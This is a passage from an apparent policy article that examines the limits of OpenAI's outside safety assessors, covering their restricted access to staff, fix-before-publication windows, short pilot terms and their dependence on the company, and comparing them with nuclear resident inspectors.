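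Critics also object to the assessors' limited contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Korbak and colleagues had warned in October that OpenAI might give outside auditors much narrower access than it had promised, and the November terms partly confirm this.

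OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Allowing this time is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify when assessors find that the company broke its own rules.

Embedded evaluators can replace some of the independent criticism that a company loses when safety staff leave, but the present pilots can't do much for continuity. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, less than half the typical stay of a safety leader. The evaluators also depend on the company they evaluate. Transluce reduces this dependence by accepting no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI still approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access.

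Nuclear power has a stronger version of this arrangement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating plant and moves them on after several years so that they don't become too close to the staff. The inspectors have a legal right to be there, and the plant's owner can't choose more agreeable ones. AI assessors have only a contract, which the company can decline to renew. Until a law gives them access, their best protection is probably the right to publish what they asked to see and what the company refused. Transluce has said it will publish this information.
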